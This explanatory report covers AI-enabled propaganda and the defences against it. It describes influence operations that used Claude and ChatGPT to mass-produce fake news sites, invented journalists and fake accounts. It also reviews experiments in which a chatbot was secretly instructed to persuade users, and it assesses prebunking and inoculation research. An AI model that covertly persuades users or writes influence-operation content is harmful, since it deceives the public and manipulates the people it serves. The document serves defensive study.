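# Defences against AI-enabled propaganda and manipulation: inoculating the public, hardening social media and shielding decision makers

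## What the defences are meant to stop

AI-enabled propaganda is the use of artificial intelligence to write, adapt or deliver messages that aim to change what people believe or do. Governments, political parties and hired firms made propaganda long before language models existed, and they now use the models for many of the same methods, including slanted news, invented authors and fake accounts. Researchers use the term "influence operation" for an organised and usually covert effort to shape what a population believes, discusses or does. Language models lower the cost of writing and translating propaganda. They can also be used to argue one-on-one with large numbers of people, which earlier propagandists could not do at that scale.

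Researchers usually measure such a conversation by its persuasive effect, the average change in attitude it causes, mostly in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can. In text conversations, AI systems have now beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Whether that gives anyone much power over a whole population is disputed.

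### One operation, step by step

An influence operation has to complete five steps: produce content, run accounts or outlets to carry it, gain distribution beyond those accounts, reach an audience that pays attention, and affect a decision such as a vote. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents a network that managed the first two steps easily and then stalled. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network's politics differed from site to site, which fits a firm that sells influence to any paying client.

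Production was close to automatic. The operator told Claude to use a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the result directly. Some articles were new and others were rewrites of real reporting. The operator sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. The operation produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. AI developers can defend against this step by watching for such use and closing the account, as Anthropic did. That can stop an operation before it has any readers, but only if the actor depends on a model whose developer monitors for misuse.

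The operator published the articles under the names of invented journalists on about 70 websites it had set up to look like local newsrooms, and paired each site with an account on X. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, posted comments. Social networks can respond with platform hardening, which means changes that make a network harder to manipulate, such as detecting fake accounts or verifying users. One proposed way to verify users is the personhood credential, a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, which need not reveal who that person is. These measures matter more if operators move on to AI swarms, in which many AI-run accounts keep separate identities and coordinate towards one goal.

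The network struggled with distribution. It used internal links to raise its sites in search rankings and commenting accounts to push the articles on X, but the coordination was easy to see. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical pieces about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found little engagement from real people and placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, the Brookings Institution's six-category measure of an operation's impact.

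Operators do better when they use an audience that someone else has built. A Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic used Claude to write for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on 98.9 FM, and Anthropic put that operation in Category Four. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, describes two more cases. Iranian operators placed articles in news outlets under the names of fake journalists, and Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who employed them. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. It had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia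 used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

Memetic manipulation, which means spreading ideas designed so that the people who receive them pass them on, can also gain distribution without outlets or many accounts. Removing fake accounts does little against it, because real accounts do the spreading. Platforms can still attach corrections to the posts, which is a form of debunking (correcting a false claim after people have seen it). A more drastic option is to cut people off from the network temporarily.

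Once content reaches people, the defence depends largely on the reader. Inoculation builds resistance to persuasion by warning people about it and showing them a weakened, refuted example beforehand. Prebunking applies inoculation to misinformation, before people meet the false claim or manipulative technique. It is intended to improve discernment, the ability to tell manipulative or false content from sound content. General suspicion is a poor substitute, because people who distrust everything will also reject accurate reporting. Intent disclosure means telling people that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them, and of what. People could also have their own AI assistant check what reaches them.

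There is no evidence that the LKM network ever influenced a decision. Some operators bypass the public and target decision makers or their advisers directly. The actor in the Central African Republic prepared texts for the president's spokesperson, and Anthropic found that another operator had used Claude to ghost-write testimony for a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. Defences at this last step limit what reaches decision makers and by which routes.

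Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. This is partly a selection effect, because the company sees operations while people are still assembling them, and the ones it misses may do better. But outsiders have seen similar results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked institute, built with ChatGPT, that listed real experts without their consent. Its posts also reached few people.

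### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Poor distribution would matter less if the message were persuasive enough, and in experiments chatbots have been persuasive. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to the American Enterprise Institute. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive.

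*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests AI against a much higher standard than advertisements. The paper, released in June and revised in November, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations.

Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned persuader, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was an AI model, a human or, for the control group, a chatbot that kept to a non-political subject. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders were well prepared, and the debaters among them chose the issues. The human persuaders also had money at stake, with a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the randomly chosen crowd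 workers.

| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points, against control) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues known 7 days ahead; a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
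| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in total, and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every crowd worker and debater, since averages could hide a few brilliant individuals. None of the estimates exceeded the AI average.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by coaching the returning debaters and by limiting the AI. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching improved their result by 1.0 point, which was within the range of chance, and left the AI 4.1 points ahead. Debaters had been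 writing about 54 words per message and taking 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

So the AI's advantage seems to come from volume rather than rhetorical skill. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely. Accuracy mattered little, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Similarly, the LSE (London School of Economics) reports that in an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, arguments dense with information persuaded best and tended to be less accurate. These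 findings are a problem for any defence that relies on people noticing falsehoods unaided.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends from stated opinions to actions. The threefold margin may not carry over to large gifts or doorstep canvassing, because the sums were small and the canvassers had to work in text.

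In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Everyone in those experiments was paid to sit through a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people don't have to. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to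 everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

The researchers recast the answers as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the effect of the open conversation was about 12 points, nearly the same as in the British experiments. The two papers roughly agree on how persuasive a chatbot is once the argument has begun.

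Much of the difference came from exposure. Even a chatbot looking for chances to bring up basic income did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

But exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Among people who received at least one covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, which is double the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert conversations contained a median of only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because participants answered the questions right after the open conversation, whereas a covert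 remark might have come weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times the average, though the researchers caution that this comparison is not causal.

A company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder, and users notice when it does. Even the mild instruction led people to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it. However, the instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train a model specifically to persuade, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. A determined company could probably exceed 1 point, but reaching 21 without anyone noticing looks much harder.

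### From one conversation to a population

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two things that persuasion requires: people must receive a message, and they must accept it. Splitting each of these in two gives a rough formula for the effect on a whole population:

average change = share of people reached × share of those who engage × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

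In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, an operation advertises a persuasive chatbot. The advertisements reach 20% of adults, and 2% of those, or 40,000 people, hold a full conversation with the chatbot. The conversation shifts their views by 13 points on average, and 15% of that shift remains some months later. The average lasting change across all adults is 0.20 × 0.02 × 13 × 0.15, or about 0.008 points. Researchers running a survey experiment on the same chatbot would measure 13 points, because they choose who takes part, pay them to engage, and measure the shift immediately.

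A propagandist can gain more from a radio station than from a better model. Doubling the chatbot's persuasive power would raise the result to 0.016. A dull state broadcaster that reaches 60% of adults and holds the attention of half of them, but shifts those listeners by only 1 point, with the same 15% lasting, would achieve 0.045. That is almost six times the result of the original chatbot campaign.

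The formula is crude. It treats the four factors as independent, but people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. It also counts only one contact per person, and nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated open conversations add up. Finally, an average is the wrong measure where the effect is concentrated, because those 40,000 people could matter a good deal if they all lived in one marginal constituency.

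### The dispute over mass persuasion

Concern about AI persuasion predates the systems that prompted the experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, argued in 2020 that AI persuasion tools could seriously damage public reasoning before anyone built artificial general intelligence. Barnes (2021) was more guarded in *Risks from AI persuasion*, having found no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so a short exchange with an untrusted stranger should rarely change how they act in important matters. By 2023, proposals for containing persuasive AI included bans, mandatory identification of AI agents, truthfulness standards and legal remedies, though even their advocates expected each to have gaps.

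The sceptical view has held up well for whole populations. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to swing elections significantly in the near future, and worries more about a slow erosion of trust in institutions. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but holds that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Anthropic usage figures cited by Velez and colleagues support them, since only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

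Scepticism is weaker as a forecast, because it rests mainly on low reach and low engagement, and both can change. Barnes made this point too, arguing that personal interaction time limits existing persuasion and that friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do. If people come to spend hours a day with AI companions, those systems could shift opinion a great deal even if they persuade no better than a human friend. An operation can also succeed without winning over a majority, since a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close election, and some propaganda changes only what people discuss, not what they believe.

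## Prebunking videos on YouTube, on Instagram and across the European Union

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google, its research unit Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot ran the largest prebunking campaign so far. Their short cartoons about manipulation reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Campaigns like this are based on a psychological theory from the early 1960s and on experiments that mostly measure whether people can name a manipulative technique when a researcher asks them to. A video of under two minutes improves that skill. It is much less certain that people use the skill while scrolling, or that they believe and share fewer falsehoods as a result.

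### From single beliefs to techniques

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 to protect "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them disputed, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. These beliefs are fragile because nobody has had to defend them. McGuire modelled his solution on vaccines. A weakened virus can prompt the body to make antibodies, and a weakened argument against a belief might similarly prompt people to prepare counterarguments.

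The warning in an inoculation treatment gives people a reason to be on guard, and the refuted example gives them an answer to use when they meet the full argument. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an experiment in which researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation they were about to see. This partly protected them. In another experiment, on the false claim that scientists disagree about whether humans cause climate change, inoculation worked for both Democrats and Republicans, according to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*.

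Protecting one belief at a time requires somebody to know the false claim in advance. That is feasible for predictable rumours, such as those about vote counting, but not for most of what a propagandist with a language model can produce. Researchers therefore began to teach people to recognise manipulation techniques. Different falsehoods often rely on the same techniques, as Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) argue in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, and people can learn to recognise a technique without knowing the facts of the case. Roozenbeek and colleagues made videos about five of them: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones), scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers, explains the technique and illustrates it with a harmless,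 funny example, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The examples avoid politics so that viewers don't dismiss the lesson as partisan.

A drawback of teaching people to spot manipulation techniques is that they learn to judge a post's style, which is an imperfect guide to its truth. An honest report of a disaster may be full of emotional language, and a manipulative post may contain no false statements.

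### Two videos on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested their videos on 6,464 Americans in six online experiments. Participants watched either an inoculation video or a clip about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, with effects of 0.28 to 0.68 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Effects on what people said they would share were weaker, from 0.10 to 0.34, and were not statistically significant for two of the five videos.

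Then the researchers ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements for American adults who had recently watched political or news content. Over 15 days, 967,347 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of about 5 cents each. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of them a headline and one optional question, which asked what technique, if any, the headline used. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as alternatives. A control group of similar users answered the same questions without seeing a video.

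The researchers calculated from 22,632 answers that the videos had raised correct recognition by about 5%. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's h, the equivalent of d for percentages, just below the 0.10 they had set beforehand as the smallest effect that would matter. The false-dichotomy video exceeded that threshold, at 0.13, while the one on emotional language reached only 0.05. At 5 cents a view, each additional correct answer cost somewhat over a dollar, which is cheap if the answer reflects a useful skill.

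The test could not establish that it does. YouTube does not release data on what individual users watch, so the researchers could not see whether anyone's behaviour changed, and they did not ask about belief. The typical respondent answered 18 hours after the video, so any effect over the following weeks is unknown. None of the questions included a neutral headline, so a viewer who had come to see emotional language everywhere would have answered every question about emotional language correctly.

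### A 19-second video on Instagram

An Instagram campaign had a much larger measured effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, which featured the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In February 2025 the video ran as an advertisement between Stories and reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, a quiz showed users another invented headline with two possible answers. The researchers collected 403 answers from people who had watched the video and 403 from a control group. Of the viewers, 59.6% recognised the emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points. The researchers repeated the quiz five months later, probably with different people from the same groups,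 and found a gap of 22 points.

There are good reasons to discount this result. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers used birth months, a reasonable substitute. But they invited only those who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of the people it had reached, and applied no such filter to the control group. People willing to watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already have been better at spotting it. The stable gap after five months doesn't rule this out, because a pre-existing difference between the groups would also have lasted. Both groups also scored about six points higher at the follow-up, even though the control group had been taught nothing, so the mix of respondents had probably changed.

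The control group's 38% is also odd, because guessing would have produced 50%. Something about the question or its layout seems to have steered people towards the wrong answer. The viewers scored less than ten percentage points above guessing.

Most of the people the video reached did not watch half of it. If the video caused the whole gap and had no effect on those who stopped early, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points (0.12 × 21.4). As on YouTube, the quiz included no headline free of manipulation, and the researchers did not measure belief or sharing. They did count clicks on a link to learn more, which were about three times as frequent among viewers (0.31% against 0.11%), but selection could explain that difference too.

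### Election videos in 12 European countries

The 2024 campaign used three videos, on scapegoating, decontextualisation (leaving out context that would change how people understand a fact) and discrediting opponents through personal attacks. Google's quiz questions on YouTube showed an average improvement of 1.53%. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over about three months after the vote. Participants watched a 50-second video about one tactic or, in the control group, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. In France, Germany and Italy, some watched 20-second versions.

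Unlike the YouTube and Instagram quizzes, these surveys included non-manipulative items. For example, one manipulative headline blamed teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses, and its non-manipulative counterpart gave the share of Americans with a shopping addiction. Participants rated how manipulative each item was from 1 to 7, said how willing they would be to share it, and picked the tactic it used from a list that included "None of the above". The table gives the effects relative to the control group, in Cohen's d.

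| Video | Naming the tactic in manipulative items | Clearing sound items ("None of the above") | Gap in manipulativeness ratings | Gap in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating, 50 seconds | +0.36 | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Scapegoating, 20 seconds | +0.21 | −0.19 | +0.03 (within chance) | +0.08 |
| Decontextualisation, 50 seconds | +0.32 | −0.19 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Decontextualisation, 20 seconds | +0.28 | −0.24 | +0.03 (within chance) | +0.10 |
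| Discrediting, 50 seconds | +0.21 | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Discrediting, 20 seconds | +0.10 | −0.09 | +0.09 | +0.13 |

The ratings are the most direct measure of discernment. People in the control group rated manipulative items 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than sound ones, and the 50-second videos widened that gap by roughly 0.2. When each country was analysed separately, discernment improved in only five of the twelve: Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland. Many of the national samples were too small to detect an effect of this size, so the results don't clearly show that the videos failed in the other seven. Some effects were also weaker among less educated participants, which is a drawback for a defence meant to protect the whole public.

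Sharing improved because participants unexpectedly became more willing to share sound items. Their willingness to share manipulative ones barely changed, and it rose slightly after the long scapegoating video. These results all concern what people said they would do. The surveys could not measure any influence on votes because the election was over.

### Sharper judgement or general suspicion

After every one of the six videos, people wrongly saw a tactic in sound items more often than the control group did. This is the main criticism of prebunking: it may simply make people suspicious. Researchers separate suspicion from discernment with signal detection theory, a method that grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. It needs two numbers. H is the share of manipulative items that a person calls manipulative, and F is the share of sound items that the same person calls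 manipulative. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. A higher d′ means better discernment. Pfander, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, uses c to measure scepticism. Here c is zero for someone who leans neither way, and falls below zero as a person becomes more inclined to call things manipulative.

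Suppose that before training people flag 70% of manipulative items and 30% of sound ones. The z values are 0.52 and −0.52, so d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. After training they flag 80% and 42%. The z values are now 0.84 and −0.20, so d′ is practically unchanged at 1.04, but c has fallen to −0.32. A quiz with only manipulative headlines would show a ten-point improvement. If people had flagged 80% and 20% after training, d′ would have risen to 1.68 and c would have stayed at 0.

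Suspicion does more harm when most content is sound. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them manipulative, the people in the first example would catch 35 manipulative posts before training and 40 afterwards. The number of sound posts they wrongly suspect would also rise, from 285 to 399.

In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this method to earlier inoculation studies and found that participants became more sceptical but not more discerning. A separate team collected new data the next year and reached the same conclusion, and proponents of inoculation replied with a larger analysis (Stafford, *Helping people spot misinformation*). That analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), re-examined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved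 discernment without making participants generally more suspicious or more credulous.

That reply is not decisive, because the 33 experiments are not independent. Stafford points out that they all come from the same extended research group, so a shared flaw would affect the combined result however many people took part. For example, the test items might have been unrealistically easy to tell apart after the lesson. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reaches the opposite conclusion. In that analysis, inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to call information false but did not improve discernment. Paying people for correct answers did improve it.

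The European surveys give mixed evidence on whether the videos helped people recognise manipulation or only made them more suspicious. People named tactics in sound items more often, but they did not rate those items as any more manipulative. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wrong answers in the multiple-choice list confused participants. That is plausible, and for the 50-second videos the gain on manipulative items was clearly larger than the loss on sound ones. For the 20-second versions, the two nearly cancelled out, as they would if people had only become more suspicious. The researchers' combined score for "technique discernment" cannot settle the question. It is the share of manipulative items correctly named minus the share of sound items correctly judged free of tactics, so someone who saw a tactic in every item would get the highest possible score.

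The evidence suggests that the longer videos produce a small but real improvement on items that resemble the lesson. It is doubtful that they do the same for ordinary true and false news, where style is often a poor guide to accuracy. Inoculation does not have to make people more suspicious, though. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a form of inoculation that emphasised accuracy slightly improved people's judgement of false statements against climate action (an effect of 0.11) without changing how they judged true ones.

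### Teaching that persuasion is not proof of falsehood

If the danger is that people mistake persuasive messages for false ones, a lesson can address that directly. Guo, Ye and colleagues tried this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (October 2026). Earlier researchers had chosen by hand which techniques to teach. Guo and colleagues instead used a language model to code the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each occurred in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information tended to occur together.

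They then recruited 749 American adults and randomly assigned each to one of five conditions. The full briefing described the 13 groups, offered practice with feedback, and included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. In the other conditions, participants received only the techniques, only the reminder, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Every participant rated how believable 20 claims were from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and AI had written the 13 false ones.

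On average, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. For claims about subjects participants found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). The result was slightly more favourable on a secondary measure, the chance that a participant would rank a true claim above a false one, which rose from 76% to 80%. Belief in true claims was almost the same under all five briefings, at 5.08 to 5.09.

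The briefing did not make people more cynical, but its benefit was small and uncertain. Participants reported their familiarity only after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their answers. More people dropped out of the longer briefings, so those who remained may have been more motivated.

The reminder mattered more when Guo and colleagues briefed language models to judge claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling true from false when it was given the techniques without the reminder, because it lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones. It improved when it was given both. The researchers also tested giving the techniques to a propagandist, which raised the average believability of AI-written falsehoods from 2.68 to 2.94 on the seven-point scale, as judged by a language model playing the part of American adults. Briefing the judges more than cancelled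 that gain. Nobody has shown that human readers would react the same way, since the researchers thought it inappropriate to expose people to so much deliberately persuasive false content.

### Using the lesson without being asked

In all these tests, a question directs people's attention to manipulation, which a social media feed does not do. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) had participants scroll through a simulated feed and interrupted them partway with the 90-second video on emotional language that Roozenbeek and colleagues had used. Four experiments with 3,832 people varied the feed's content.

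The video had no meaningful effect on likes or shares of real tweets, but these were emotional and not necessarily misleading, so a well-trained person had no particular reason to avoid them. When the feed contained invented posts using a mixture of manipulative techniques, the video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative ones. Sharing fell only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts using the one technique covered in the video and their neutral counterparts, and the reduction was a modest 0.16 standard deviations.

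*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,430 people in the UK on a simulated platform with real misinformation posts. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more effectively than tags that marked them as false. However, a review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation improved people's discernment of misinformation but did not significantly change their intention to share it.

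Researchers can only measure what people really share on a live network, and the most direct attempt to do so failed for technical reasons. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, aimed at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They compared people targeted with the emotional-language video to those targeted with a video about children's learning. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites. The second campaign also produced no meaningful change.

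That result is inconclusive, because Twitter's privacy rules prevented the researchers from knowing who had seen the advertisements, and they estimate that only 7.5% of the accounts in their sample did. Even a substantial effect on those people would have been too diluted to detect in the sample average. The researchers also found that they could obtain significant effects in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed, which is a reason to be cautious about any field study that reports a success within one conveniently chosen period.

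### How long protection lasts

Estimates of how long a video's effect lasts range from two days to five months. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of the emotional-language video faded within 48 hours. The five-month estimate comes from Instagram and is subject to the selection problems already described.

Maertens and colleagues tested more systematically how long protection lasts, in five experiments with 11,759 Americans summarised in Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. They compared a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game in which players spread misinformation, and a video about emotional manipulation. The game's effect was undetectable after nine days. The text's effect had weakened and was inconclusive after 30 days, but in the final experiment the video still helped people spot manipulative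 content after the same period. Protection fell fastest in the first few days. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one of nearly two minutes, which is more encouraging than the European results for 20-second versions.

Memory was a better predictor of lasting protection than motivation. Maertens and colleagues therefore compared different booster sessions about ten days after the first video. A booster that repeated how to recognise manipulation but left out the warning preserved the full original effect at 30 days. Repeating the entire video, or only the warning, preserved about 86%. This result is slightly awkward for inoculation theory, in which the warning is supposed to be half of the treatment. People may need the warning only once, or the videos may work largely as ordinary teaching.

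The differences between boosters are less certain than the precise figures make them look, because up to 60% of participants in one of the experiments had dropped out by day 30. Still, a campaign that wants protection on election day should show its video in the last few weeks before the vote and follow it with a short reminder. Showing it only once, months ahead, would rely on the most optimistic evidence available.

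### Calm arguments full of facts

The videos teach people to notice outrage, scapegoats and personal attacks. The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and did not depend on the techniques the videos cover. A viewer who has learned to distrust words like "horrifying" will see nothing wrong with a calm message that cites six statistics, one of which is invented.

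Decontextualisation is the tactic closest to the problem, because a fact-heavy argument can mislead by leaving facts out. It was also the hardest tactic for participants in the European surveys to identify. They identified it in 36% of the relevant items, compared with 53% for scapegoating and 58% for discrediting. Both videos about it lowered participants' confidence in their own ability, which may be justified, because a reader can see an insult in the message itself but needs some knowledge of the subject to notice a missing fact.

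Some evidence suggests that training also helps people recognise techniques it does not cover. In the European surveys, the long videos helped people recognise at least one tactic they had not covered. But the scapegoating videos, for instance, also led people to find tactics in sound items of the other types, so part of that wider protection was greater suspicion. The playbook experiment is closer to the AI case because AI wrote all its false claims, and the benefit was clearest where people knew least. But participants judged short claims one at a time and did not face a system that could answer each objection with more evidence.

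Another option is to inoculate people against a chatbot's likely misuse of specific facts. In *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, videos about rhetorical tricks, videos about factual errors and videos combining both were about equally effective, and they increased people's willingness to vaccinate. Fact-based training therefore need not be weaker than training about techniques, but its makers must know the subject and the errors beforehand, which is the limit that led researchers to focus on techniques.

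The warning is the part of inoculation most likely to carry over. It does not depend on style, and it can give people a reason to check a fluent argument before they accept it. But they need a source outside the conversation to find out which of the six statistics is invented.

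## Prebunking election rumours and discrediting AI sources in advance

A prebunk about specific facts can answer a calm, detailed falsehood that a lesson on manipulative style would miss. Traditionally, an expert had to write one for each rumour, but language models can now do most of that writing. In two American experiments before the 2024 election, AI-written prebunks lowered belief in false rumours about voting by about 0.3 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and part of the effect lasted at least a week. Other researchers have tried warning people that AI-generated text is unreliable, which requires no knowledge of the rumour. The warnings made people trust AI less but did not reliably stop a misleading article from influencing them.

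### A template for any rumour

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to write prebunks with a language model, keeping a fixed prompt and changing the rumour. The idea is the same as in mRNA vaccines, whose makers can keep the basic design and change the genetic sequence when a new virus appears. The operator gives the model the name of the rumour, an article that promotes it and a set of facts about election security. The first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and facts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

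The prompt specifies an article in three parts. The first is a warning that people spread false claims about elections. The second is a "weakened dose" of two or three sentences that imitate the rumour in an exaggerated form. The third refutes the claim and explains the tactics behind it. Linegar explains in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that the weakened dose is the difficult part because it has to make the claim clear without making it persuasive.

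The researchers did most of the human work on the first rumour, voter fraud. They reviewed a draft article, edited the prompt and generated a new draft, repeating this until the article needed no more changes. They then used the finished prompt for four more rumours: inaccurate voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines and "blue shift", the claim that changes in vote totals after election day were fraudulent.

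Their review missed at least one error. The voter fraud article describes a recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which Joe Biden gained 99 votes and Donald Trump lost 261. It gives these changes as 0.0017% of the 2.1 million ballots, but the correct figure is about 0.017%. The article's conclusion still holds, but a tenfold error in an official prebunk would give critics an easy reason to dismiss it.

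### Five rumours in August 2024

Linegar and colleagues tested the articles on 4,293 registered voters. Each participant read either a prebunk about one of the five rumours or an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

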